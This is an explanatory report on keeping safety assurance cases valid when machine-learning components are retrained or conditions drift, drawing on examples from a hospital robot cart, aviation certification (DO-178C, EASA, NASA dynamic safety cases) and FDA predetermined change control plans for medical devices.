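| Images | Old model right | New model right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people on the floor | 48 (96%) | 28 (56%) |
| 950 other people | 902 (94.9%) | 932 (98.1%) |
| All 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 960 (96%) |

A claim that the detector reports at least 95% of people on the floor would now be false, as would any claim above it that depends on the cart stopping for them, even though the detector would still report at least 95% of the people in the test set. If the safety case contains only the test-set claim, the developer could replace the old test report with the new one, and the diagram would look slightly stronger than before.

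The new model might still cause less harm in total. Suppose that missing someone on the floor is ten times as likely to cause an injury as missing anyone else, because that person can't step aside. The new model then does more harm than the old one if people on the floor make up more than about one in 130 of the people the cart meets. The hospital can't get that frequency from a test set, especially one built to include many difficult cases, so it would need to estimate it in stage 1. It might reasonably reject the new model even if it would cause less harm in total, because the model protects people who can walk at the expense of those who can't.

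The evidence for the loss is also much stronger than the evidence for the gain. If the two models were equally good, each of the 50 changed answers would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 30 would occur about one time in five. On the same assumption, the chance that all 20 changes in the floor group would be losses is about one in a million. Even if the engineers had looked through 100 groups to find this one, the chance of finding such a result would be less than one in 10,000.

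A limit on the negative flip rate would not solve the problem, because the rate doesn't depend on which images the new errors involve. It would still be 2% if the 20 new errors were spread evenly and only about one involved a person on the floor. The developer therefore has to set requirements for each hazardous group, and can agree the limits with a regulator before retraining. This is possible only if somebody has thought of the group and has collected and labelled enough images of it. With five images of people on the floor instead of 50, a similar decline would mean two more errors, which could easily be due to chance.

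The numbers in this example are invented, but the problem occurs in real models. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) finds that the most obvious way to update a model, retraining it on the old and new data together, improves accuracy but produces a high rate of negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports a training method that produces fewer flips with the same or better accuracy on two standard image datasets, though a lower rate doesn't show which inputs the remaining flips affect.

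Retesting only the cases where the old model was unsure would miss some flips, because some affect answers that models gave with high confidence. The updated model may also be worse on the 930 images that both models get right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how an updated model can still classify an image correctly but lose its robustness to small changes in that image. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends against deploying an update merely because it improves the average score, and asks for evidence that the remaining risk is still acceptable.

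### Transfer assurance

Repeating all six stages of AMLAS is the safest response to retraining, but, as with infusion pumps, the expense could discourage developers from fixing a known weakness. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the work in proportion to the change. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep, or "freeze", many of a network's layers and retrain only the others.

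Their process begins during the original development. After completing AMLAS, engineers identify which changes in the world would undermine the evidence, assumptions and context in the case, then build monitors for those changes. For example, a system whose speech recogniser was trained on adult voices needs a way to detect that a child is speaking.

Another of their examples is an object classifier that is right 87% of the time and meets a certain dangerous object about once in ten hours, so it makes a dangerous mistake about once in 77 hours. If the object became five times as common, the classifier would make one about every 15 hours, even with the model unchanged. Picardi and colleagues suggest counting how often the classifier reports the object. This would be useful, but a classifier that fails to recognise the object in its new surroundings would also fail to count it. Some of their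 other monitors avoid this weakness by using a separate source of information. For instance, a car's satellite positioning can show that it is on a motorway, where a detected 30 mph sign is probably an error.

When a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to improve the model, Picardi and colleagues expect engineers, not software, to assess the effect on the safety case and write down their reasons. The engineers may decide to restrict the system's use and leave the model unchanged. Otherwise, they plan the retraining together with the new assurance work, choosing a way to retrain that limits how much of the case they have to redo. They then retrain the model, repeat the necessary parts of AMLAS and update the monitors.

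### What could stay fixed

Picardi and colleagues illustrate the reduction in work with one brief example, in which a new subclass of object is identified. Developers collect a small set of new data and relabel some of the old data. They must justify the new data and labels, but may not need to do more work on the historic data or the frozen parts of the model. The table below applies the same reasoning to the hospital cart.

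| Change to the training data | What could stay | What needs reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| More images of the same kinds of people and corridors | Hazards, requirements, checks on the old images | New images and labels, training, tests of the model |
| Images of a new group, such as people in wheelchairs | Hazards, most requirements, checks on the old images | The list of groups the detector must handle, new images and labels, training, tests of the model |
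| Corrected labels on old images | Hazards, requirements | All labels made in the same way (including those in the verification data), training, tests of the model |
| Images from Block C, where the hospital now wants to use the cart | The records of how the team collected and checked the Block B images | Hazards, requirements, all data, training, tests of the model |

Every row includes the tests of the model, which are still needed when layers are frozen. The frozen layers produce the same intermediate results as before for any given image, but the retrained layers turn those results into the final answer, so they can change the answer for any image. Freezing may make large changes less likely, but it doesn't limit them to images of wheelchairs. Evidence about a frozen layer remains valid, but AMLAS's verification claim is about the answers of the whole model.

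Engineers can limit the effects of retraining more reliably by using separate models. If a light sensor switches between a day detector and a night detector, retraining the night detector cannot change the day detector's outputs. The daytime tests remain valid as long as the sensor switches correctly and neither detector uses computing power the other needs.

With a single model, most of the work that could be saved is on the requirements and the old data. That could still be worthwhile, since the developer would not have to justify 20,000 old labels again. A computer can repeat the image tests with little effort, but the two-week corridor trial is more of a problem. Transfer assurance does not yet have a method for deciding whether a shorter trial would be enough after a small update.

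Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they proposed a process and illustrated it with examples, but did not retrain a model or update a real safety case. They had no strategy yet for assuring part of a model that learns incrementally, and no guidance on when to gather data, relabel it or restrict the system's use. Two years later, Paterson and colleagues still described the work on through-life assurance as ongoing.

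*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats changes to learned components separately from other changes. It allows developers to reuse some of the original evidence but describes extra verification as "almost certain" to be necessary for learned components. If the new evidence doesn't fully answer an objection, the objection stays visible in the argument. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update may need only local work if the component keeps to its contract with the rest of the system. For a retrained detector, most of the work is finding out whether it does. The paper lists the rules for deciding when local work is enough as a subject for research.

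### Two tools for finding the affected evidence

In 2022, two groups proposed software to help with the impact assessment. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, consider a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. They tag each assumption and item of evidence with terms such as "braking distance", and try to express each one as a measurement or a logical formula. An engineer can then search by tag and have the software check whether each tagged item is still true.

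One of their formulas concerns false alarms. If the detector reports an obstacle that isn't there, the vehicle stops, which is harmless if whatever is behind it can stop too. Suppose the trucks behind stay at least four metres back and can stop in three. If the factory buys heavier trucks that need five metres, the assumption that they can stop in time becomes false, even though the camera, detector and vehicle haven't changed. A search for "braking distance" finds this assumption, and the software reports that it no longer holds.

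A formula can also show that a change is harmless. For example, if the detector processes more frames per second, the vehicle reacts sooner and stops in a shorter distance. The software can check this and leave the claim unchanged. The check covers only what the formula includes, so Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some of the original tests in case the argument has gaps.

They sort changes by how much work each one causes. In the easiest case, all the evidence remains valid and an engineer only updates the stored values. In other cases, the team can restore the evidence, perhaps by collecting more data. If the argument itself no longer fits, as when a different type of model can fail in different ways, people probably have to rewrite it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* instead divides the work by how much is at stake, using automation for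 low-impact claims and reserving manual review for the most serious ones.

The other proposal, by Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022), is narrower but deals more directly with training data. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* focuses on arguments that a component's developers used sufficient data. The method starts with a change in the range of inputs the component has to handle, such as a newly discovered dangerous situation on the road. Software then analyses how the change affects the datasets and performance requirements, partly by calculation, and recommends what the safety engineers should do. Cârlan and colleagues built the method into FASTEN, an existing engineering tool, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving.

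Cârlan and colleagues' tool would be more useful before retraining, when a developer needs to know what data to collect. Cheng and colleagues' tool covers more of the safety case, including physical assumptions such as braking distances. After retraining, a search for "detection" would correctly return nearly everything about the detector, so it wouldn't narrow the work. The tool would instead help by automatically rerunning the linked measurements.

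Both groups showed that they could build their tools. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how many affected items their prototype found or missed, or how much time it saved. Nobody appears to have published a later test of either tool. In their 2025 paper on product lines, Murphy and colleagues say only that Cârlan and colleagues' procedure works with one particular argument template.

*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) is the closest later work, though it uses a different tool. It presents part of a safety argument for an automated valet parking system as a computer program. When a requirement changes, the Evidential Tool Bus reruns the checks that directly use that requirement, and reruns later checks only if the earlier results change. Engineers still have to write and validate the program by hand.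 The trial connected only some of the tools that a complete case would need and didn't assess how far to trust each piece of evidence.

The traced example is a changed requirement, and a retrained detector would be harder to handle. At least one figure in its test report would almost always differ from the old report, so a tool that looks for any difference would rerun every later check. Comparing each new result with the threshold in its claim would avoid this, but the claims would need a threshold for each hazardous group. With only an overall threshold of 95%, the tool would accept the cart's new detector based on its 960 correct answers, regardless of its results for each group.

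## Civil aviation: certified software and NASA's updatable assurance cases

The methods for updating an assurance case all start from a written argument, but nobody has written one for most airliner software. Manufacturers get this software approved by meeting a list of objectives, and they seldom have to submit an explicit argument that meeting them makes the aircraft safe. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* says that compliance with DO-178B was the main route to approval for about two decades. Its successor, DO-178C, came out in December 2011 and serves the same purpose.

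The number of objectives depends on the worst failure the software could contribute to. Level A software, which could contribute to a catastrophic failure, has the most objectives, and Level E software has none.

### The argument hidden in DO-178C

Rushby complains that DO-178C contains no explicit rationale. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct that rationale for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They used DO-178C's own wording where they could, guessed as little as possible, and finished the argument before judging it.

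Their top claim for Level D, the least critical level with any objectives, is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two claims support it:

- The software's high-level requirements properly refine the requirements that the aircraft's designers gave to the software.
- The finished code properly implements those high-level requirements.

A separate confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence for these claims. It covers planning, checks on the verification results, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator.

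Both main claims are about correctness, while the top claim is about safety. Suppose a system has to warn the crew when the aircraft can't stop on the remaining runway, but the formula in its requirements works only on dry runways. The programmers could implement the formula perfectly, and the system would still fail to warn the crew on a wet runway. Holloway and Graydon therefore had to add an assumption that a separate safety process supplies adequate requirements. They think it holds in civil aviation, because the software developers must also tell the people assessing the whole system's safety about any requirements they add. But the assumption can fail. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its designers had specified.

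The reconstruction was less successful at explaining why particular objectives are enough. At Level D, developers must show that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent, comply with the system requirements, and can be traced to them. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation of why those checks suffice, so their diagram just states that they do. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members mostly agreed that the objectives were necessary but disagreed about why, and even more about which objectives belonged at which level.

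This leaves applicants who propose a substitute with the difficulty Rushby described. The objectives may still be useful, since engineers can agree on a good precaution for different reasons. Holloway and Graydon thought an alternative route to approval based on explicit assurance cases was feasible, and their work contributed to an FAA effort to define a small set of "overarching properties" for that purpose.

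### Changing approved software

When a manufacturer changes approved software, it must determine how the regulator will approve the change and how much verification to repeat. American and European rules class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and as major otherwise. The length of the edit doesn't matter, so a one-character change to a braking threshold could be major, while a new typeface on a maintenance screen could be minor.

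Under DO-178C, developers use change impact analysis to decide what to re-verify. They first check whether the change affects the system safety assessment, which might move the software to a more demanding level. They then work out which requirements and code the change could affect, including code that nobody edited. To do this, they can follow trace links between requirements, code and tests, rather than a GSN diagram, and analyse timing and data flow. Finally, they repeat the verification for the affected parts.

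The savings depend on showing that most of the program is unaffected. For a retrained network, as with the linen cart's detector, the same analysis would usually show that the whole network is affected. The main argument is also hard to make for a network, because engineers can't break "recognise the runway centreline" down into requirements for individual weights, and an auditor can't trace a weight back to a requirement.

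### Rules for learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published plans for learned components that are more detailed than any rule now in force. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe how such systems behave and that the systems can be sensitive to model updates. It wants evidence about the data, the learning process and the finished model, along with configuration control and monitoring after deployment.

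EASA divides AI systems into levels according to the human's role. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. The table shows the status of the main documents as of September 2026.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning | Published March 2024 |
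| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments closed 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed November 2025, not yet adopted |
| Second proposal | Applies the general specifications to particular areas of aviation | Still to come |

The comment period for NPA 2025-07 closed in March, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. Much of the EU's AI Act will apply to aircraft through this proposal. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act applies to civil aviation mainly through aviation law rather than directly.

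EASA began considering individual products before the general rules were in place. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that an EASA official thought an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun alerts to be certified first. Both were forecasts and don't show that either system was approved.

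The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025, and EASA's September 2026 paper does not list it among the available guidance. Publication would not immediately make it an accepted route to approval. DO-178C, for example, was finished in 2011, but regulators did not recognise it until 2013.

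The US FAA is also developing guidance, according to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety separates "learned" systems, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. EASA's first machine-learning guidance, in 2021, covered only frozen models.

A frozen model fits the existing approval process reasonably well. The manufacturer tests one version, the regulator approves it, and every aircraft carries it until the manufacturer gets a new version approved. Engineers can still collect images in flight and use them to train the next version on the ground. If the model learns in service, it may differ from the tested version after the aircraft's first trip. Two aircraft of the same type could also end up with different models because one flies to snowy airports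 and the other doesn't. The manufacturer would then need an argument that covers every model the learning process could produce, or a separate safeguard that keeps the aircraft safe whatever the model does.

EASA's Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A developer can do this training in a simulator and freeze the model before the first flight, so reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean learning in service.

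### Tying claims to measurements

Even if a model is frozen, the runway can wear out and the airline can change how it uses the aircraft. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which connect the safety argument to monitoring so that evidence from operation can trigger a revision. Denney and Pai have since developed the idea at NASA's Ames Research Center.

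Their method uses safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a metric (something engineers can count or calculate), a threshold, and an exposure, which is the amount of operation over which they measure it. One example is a limit of one sideways runway excursion per million taxi runs. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires such indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024).

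*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) attaches indicators to the events that could lead to an accident and to the barriers meant to prevent one. These events and barrier failures are much more common than accidents, so engineers can learn about them sooner. Counting only accidents would be far too slow, because a fleet making 1,000 taxi runs a day would need almost three years to complete a million.

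They combine the measurements in a "bow tie" diagram. The initiating events are on the left, the hazard is in the middle and the possible accidents are on the right, with barriers along the paths between them. An underlying model uses the frequency of each event and the reliability of each barrier to calculate how likely an accident is. Earlier monitoring methods could show that a claim had become doubtful, and this calculation is meant to show how much the risk has changed as well.

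Denney and Pai's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* describes AdvoCATE, the software they use to build assurance cases, and reports its use on real projects with unmanned aircraft. AdvoCATE's measurement features are newer, and their implementation was still preliminary in 2024.

### An aircraft that taxis itself

The worked example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and an ordinary controller steers. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. One possible cause is that the camera can't see the centreline markings. A barrier called perception failover is supposed to disengage the network when this happens, with emergency braking as a further barrier. The aircraft is taxiing slowly at dusk, on a wet runway, in poor visibility and without a crosswind.

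All the numbers are illustrative. The failover works in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, so the engineers estimate its reliability at 75%. They set a threshold of no more than two failures in ten taxi runs. After deployment, the operator lets the aircraft drift further from the centreline before disengaging the network, to reduce the aircraft's time on the runway. The engineers then observe four failures in ten runs.

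They keep the original definition of a failure even though the operator has relaxed the barrier. This is sensible because an operator could otherwise improve its safety figures just by redefining a late response as normal.

The engineers use Bayes' rule to combine the new results with the old ones. With the distributions that Denney and Pai chose, this amounts to adding up successes and failures. The engineers use the same method to update the estimate of how often the markings are obscured.

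| Quantity | Before operation | After ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failover works | 24 of 32 (75%) | 30 of 42 (71.4%) |
| Markings are obscured | 10 of 200 (5%) | 14 of 210 (6.7%) |
| Aircraft leaves the side of the runway | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 |
| Risk category | Low | Low |

The official risk category has not changed, because each category covers a wide range of probabilities. But the aircraft is now 1.49 times as likely to leave the runway as in the approved baseline, a figure Denney and Pai call the risk ratio. If the operator then relaxes emergency braking too, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the baseline, which exceeds the safety target even if there has been no accident.

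They call this *practical drift*: people gradually loosen safeguards to improve performance and take the lack of accidents as evidence of safety. Something similar happened with the Nimrod's fuel leaks. The risk ratio helps because it compares today's risk with the approved baseline instead of with last month's risk. Several small increases that each looked acceptable then show up as one large increase.

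The example shows clearly how the calculation works, but ten runs provide very little evidence. If the failover were still exactly 75% reliable, four or more of the ten attempts would fail more than one time in five, and three or more, enough to cross the threshold, would fail almost half the time. A real indicator would need more runs, or a threshold set with the false alarm rate in mind.

The two updates also count the runs inconsistently. Denney and Pai treat all ten runs as attempts, with six successes, when they update the failover's reliability, but they assume the markings were obscured in only four of the ten when they update how often that happens. If the failover was needed only four times, it failed every time, and the six "successes" were runs that didn't test it. If it was needed ten times, the markings must have been obscured ten times. Multiplying the chance of obscured markings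 by the chance that the failover fails gives a rough check. With the published figures, this product rises by a factor of about 1.5, close to the risk ratio. With consistent counts, it rises by a factor of about 1.8 if the failover was needed four times and about 2.2 if it was needed ten times.

A more basic problem is that the first 32 tests used the original failover setting and the ten runs used the relaxed one, so adding them together treats two versions of the barrier as one. If the relaxed barrier works only 60% of the time, the combined estimate would still be 65% after 64 runs. Discarding the old tests isn't obviously better, because ten runs are too few to rely on and most of the equipment is the same. Engineers could give the old tests less weight, but they would have to justify how much less. It would be better to test the relaxed setting before using it on a runway.

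The prototype also passes only the average of each estimate into the accident calculation, so a figure based on 32 tests is treated as exact. Denney and Pai plan to carry the uncertainty through the calculation as well. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) offers another way to update confidence during operation, using a logic that represents uncertainty explicitly.

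### When to revise the case

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a set of slides, gives a simpler rule for when to change an estimate. Suppose the safety case assumes that markings are obscured in 5% of runs, based on ten cases in 200. The engineers should then expect two cases in the next 40 runs. If they see two or fewer, they keep the estimate. If they see five, the new estimate is 15 in 240, or 6.25%, and they should expect 2.5 cases in the following 40. This rule will tend to overstate the risk over time because, unlike the Bayesian calculation, it never lowers the estimate after good results.

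The slides also set out what to do once the engineers have recalculated the risk of an accident. The main cases are:

| What the measurements show | Response |
|---|---|
| Events, barriers and accident risk are no worse than predicted | Keep the assessment. The design may be more cautious than it needs to be. |
| Events and barriers are no worse than predicted, but accident risk is higher | Treat the design as incomplete |
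| Events are more common or barriers weaker, but accident risk is within the target | Improve the barriers or accept the risk |
| Accident risk is above the target | Reassess and redesign, in most cases after stopping operation |

The second row is especially useful for detecting causes that nobody listed. If every listed cause is under control and the aircraft still leaves the runway more often than predicted, there is probably another cause. Indicators for the individual barriers could all look normal in that case, so engineers also need to count accidents and near misses.

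Some evidence can also change during a single taxi run. For example, an item of evidence might count as good only if a signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. AdvoCATE can colour the item green, orange or red and then colour the claims above it. Denney and colleagues offer a strict rule, under which one red sub-claim turns the parent claim red, and a permissive rule, under which a green sub-claim can prevent this. The strict rule makes more sense when the argument needs every sub-claim to be true.

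A person still has to review claims that have no number attached, such as a claim that the list of hazards is complete.

### Was the argument wrong from the start?

According to the same slides, arguments should not be updated frequently, and one that needs updating after operation "was invalid to begin". The assurance cases can still be updatable because most of the updates in the method change the estimates and leave the reasoning alone. For example, if the argument is that risk is acceptable as long as the failover works at least 75% of the time, a new measurement can show that this condition is not met without showing any fault in the argument.

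The remark fits a demanding standard for assurance cases. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) says a compelling argument must be "indefeasible", which roughly means that its authors can't think of any new information that would change the conclusion. If ordinary operation soon produces such information, they probably missed something they should have considered.

But it is too strong as a general rule, since even a good inductive argument can have a false conclusion, and a claim made with 95% confidence should sometimes turn out to be wrong. It also matters whether the engineers have learned something new about the same system or somebody has changed the system.

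| What happened | The old argument | The old evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed, but the failover proves less reliable than the tests suggested | Its estimate was too high | Still applies, together with the new results |
| Worn paint hides the markings more often | May have been right for the old conditions | Failover tests may still apply, but the frequency of obscured markings needs new data |
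| The operator delays the failover | May have been right for the old setting | Describes a setting no longer in use |
| The developer retrains the network | May have been right for the old network | Tests of the old network need repeating |

Only the first row comes close to supporting the remark. In the other three, the case may have been sound for the system and conditions it described. Its writers would be at fault if they had claimed, without support, that the paint would never wear or that nobody would adjust the failover. Such unsupported claims are a real risk because Denney and Pai treat a safety case as covering what the system will continue to achieve in operation, as well as what it achieves on the first day.

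The distinction affects what engineers should do next. If the failover was always less reliable than they thought, then every aircraft with the same design has the problem, even those that have had no failures, past flights were riskier than anyone realised, and going back to an earlier setting won't help. If the relaxed setting caused the failures, the operator can restore the old one, and the old argument should apply again as long as nothing else has changed.

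Four failures in ten runs could reflect a change to the system or new knowledge about the old one. The example's counts are specific to the light, weather and runway surface, but engineers would also need to record the failover setting and the network version for each run to tell the two apart.

Denney and Pai leave out changes to the safety architecture, such as replacing a barrier. If an airline swapped the failover for another company's product, its engineers could count the new product's failures, but they would first have to work out whether it could fail in ways the bow tie doesn't show.

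## Medical devices that retrain: the FDA's predetermined change control plans

Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for learned components, but the FDA already lets manufacturers retrain the model in a medical device under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, listing the changes it expects to make and the tests each change must pass. Without a plan, a manufacturer that wanted to retrain a diagnostic model every month might have to file twelve submissions a year, so it would probably retrain less often.

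FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FDA then explained how to write a plan for an AI device in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued a new edition in August 2025. Like the infusion pump guidance, neither edition is binding.

### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the company can test. These might include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adding the patient's age as an input. The company also explains how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will make each update, and whether every device will get the same update. If hospitals get different versions, as the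 FDA sometimes allows, evidence about one hospital's version may not apply to another's.

The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will make, test and release each change. It includes the acceptance criteria, which are the results a new version must achieve before release.

The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. One of the FDA's hypothetical devices checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its maker plans to retrain the model and support more X-ray machines. Each change might be safe alone, but if the maker tests the retrained model only on images from the old machines, nobody will know how well it works on the new ones.

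### Inside the modification protocol

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. The protocol for this change has four components.

The first is data management. The company describes which patients it will collect data from and how it will decide the correct answer for each one, which FDA calls the reference standard. For the monitor, a panel of doctors might review each patient's records and agree on when that patient became unstable. The company must also keep the test data away from the people developing the model. FDA thinks test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data, because a model can learn patterns specific to one hospital and then perform badly elsewhere.

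The second is retraining. The company identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a shift in the kind of patients the device is used on. It has to justify separately any planned change to the model's architecture, such as adding layers to a neural network.

The third is performance evaluation, where the company specifies its measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The retrained monitor must give significantly fewer false alarms than the original device, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) may be lower by no more than a set amount, called the "non-inferiority margin".

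The FDA wants the company to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Suppose the margin is two percentage points and each update loses one. If the company compared each version only with the one before, five updates could all pass and leave the monitor five points worse than the original the FDA authorised. Denney and Pai's risk ratio guards against the same kind of drift.

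If a version fails, the company records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable, since a test computer can break down, but a company eager to release an update may be tempted to find such a cause.

The last component is the update procedure, in which the company explains how it will install the new version, tell users what has changed, and watch for problems. The FDA suggests that companies consider how to link adverse events to particular updates and when to go back to an earlier version. It also asks how users will see which version produced a result, which an auditor would need to know as well.

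### Caption Health's ultrasound software

Caption Health makes software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The software estimates image quality, tells the user how to move the probe, and records a clip when the image is good enough. FDA authorised the software in February 2020 through the De Novo process, which is for new types of device without a predicate. According to DiMe's *Caption Healths Regulatory Journey*, the company demonstrated the software to FDA at a meeting beforehand and obtained its first change control plan with the authorisation, almost three years before there was a law on such plans.

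The company revised the plan in submissions that the FDA cleared in September 2020 and January 2025. The summary attached to the 2025 clearance letter lists five groups of permitted changes.

| Permitted change | Tests the company must repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrain or modify the core algorithms | Verification tests and a validation test of the whole system |
| Guide users to additional views of the heart | Verification tests and two system validation tests, including usability |
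| Adjust how the software uses the algorithms, such as thresholds or refresh rate | Relevant verification tests and a system validation test |
| Add new kinds of guidance, such as how the patient should breathe | Relevant verification tests and two system validation tests, including usability |
| Support other screen sizes or change the interface | Relevant verification tests and a system validation test, including usability |

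Suppose users report that the guidance works poorly on some patients. Caption Health could collect more images of such patients and retrain the algorithm under the first row. It would keep the test data separate, check that the test data met minimum demographic requirements, and repeat the verification and system tests. If the new version met the criteria, the company could release it, notify users and update the labelling without a new submission. To put the software on a phone as well, it would have to test whether people could still use it properly on a small screen.

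Changing the plan itself is slower. According to FDA's database, the agency received the submission for the 2025 clearance on 27 September 2024 and made its decision 110 days later. The company wanted permission for a longer list of changes but had not changed the software's intended use. The new plan added two tests, one with non-expert users and one to check whether interface changes interfere with critical tasks.

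The public summary refers several times to "pre-defined acceptance criteria" without giving any numbers, so a hospital can learn what kinds of test the company will run but not how well a new version must do. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the performance requirements, though companies may leave out trade secrets. The summary also doesn't show whether the company has released any updates under the plan.

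*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices it examined from 2024 (16.7%) had predetermined change control plans. That appears to be the latest full-year count. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. The public summaries of the 168 devices often left out information that would help readers judge the tests. Only 26 gave patients' race or ethnicity, and 73 gave their sex.

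Plans are hard to count because entries in FDA's database can be wrong. The entry for Caption Health's 2025 clearance has "No" under "Predetermined Change Control Plan Authorized", although FDA wrote in the clearance letter that it had reviewed and cleared the plan. A count based on that field would miss this submission, whose whole purpose was to update a plan.

The FDA has also made a change control plan part of the definition of one type of device. In February 2023 it granted another Caption Health request, for software that estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The decision created a category for imaging software "with predetermined change control plan". The Federal Register published the formal order in June 2026.

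### Setting the pass mark in advance

Suppose a company makes software that detects a disease on scans. Its plan allows it to release a retrained model only if the lower 95% Wilson limit for the model's sensitivity is above 90%. The Wilson limit allows for luck in the choice of test patients. If the model detects a share *p* of *n* patients who have the disease, the limit is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

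where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The same observed sensitivity can pass or fail, depending on the number of patients.

| Patients detected | Observed sensitivity | Lower Wilson limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 376 of 400 | 94% | 91.2% | Pass |
| 94 of 100 | 94% | 87.5% | Fail |

With 100 patients, a model whose true sensitivity is below 90% could quite easily detect 94 of them by luck. With 400 patients, detecting 94% by luck is much less likely. Under the rule, a model must detect at least 96 patients in a test of 100, or 372 in a test of 400. In both cases, a model with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% has about a 2.4% chance of passing.

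A small test mostly harms the company. A new model with a true sensitivity of 94% has about an 83% chance of passing a test on 400 patients but only a 28% chance on 100. The rule therefore gives the company a good reason to collect more data.

The company also has to commit to the rule before it sees the results. Otherwise, after detecting 94 out of 100, it could decide that an observed sensitivity above 90% was enough. Or it could keep the Wilson limit but lower the confidence level from 95% to 80%, where 94 out of 100 would just pass. Either choice might look reasonable to a reader who didn't know when the company made it.

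A model can do well overall and still fail dangerously on one group, as with the linen cart's detector and people on the floor, so the plan also needs a criterion for each group that matters. The FDA asks companies to identify high-risk groups and to check that a gain in one measure doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another.

### Using the same test set again

The 2.4% figure is for one model tested once. Suppose the company retrains 20 times, every version has a true sensitivity of 90%, and it tests each on the same 400 patients. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%. The company could then release that version with a test report that looks the same as the report of a better model.

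In practice, successive versions make many of the same errors, so the chance would be lower. But if the 400 patients happen to be unusually easy to diagnose, every version will look more accurate than it is, and retesting on the same patients won't reveal this.

The company could allow for repeated attempts by raising the pass mark from 372 to roughly 379 out of 400, which would keep the chance of any undeserved pass over 20 attempts at about 2.5%. The result of 376 that passed earlier would then fail.

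A higher pass mark doesn't help much if the developers learn from the individual results. Suppose they study the 24 patients the model missed and adjust it until it detects 12 of them. It now detects 388 out of 400, and the lower Wilson limit is 94.8%. If the adjustments helped only with quirks of those 12 scans, the true sensitivity could still be 94%. The limit would then be too high despite being calculated correctly, because the formula is valid only if the test patients had no influence on the model.

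This can happen even if nobody trains the model on the test data, because developers who hear where the last version failed will collect more data like the cases it got wrong, as the linen cart's developer did.

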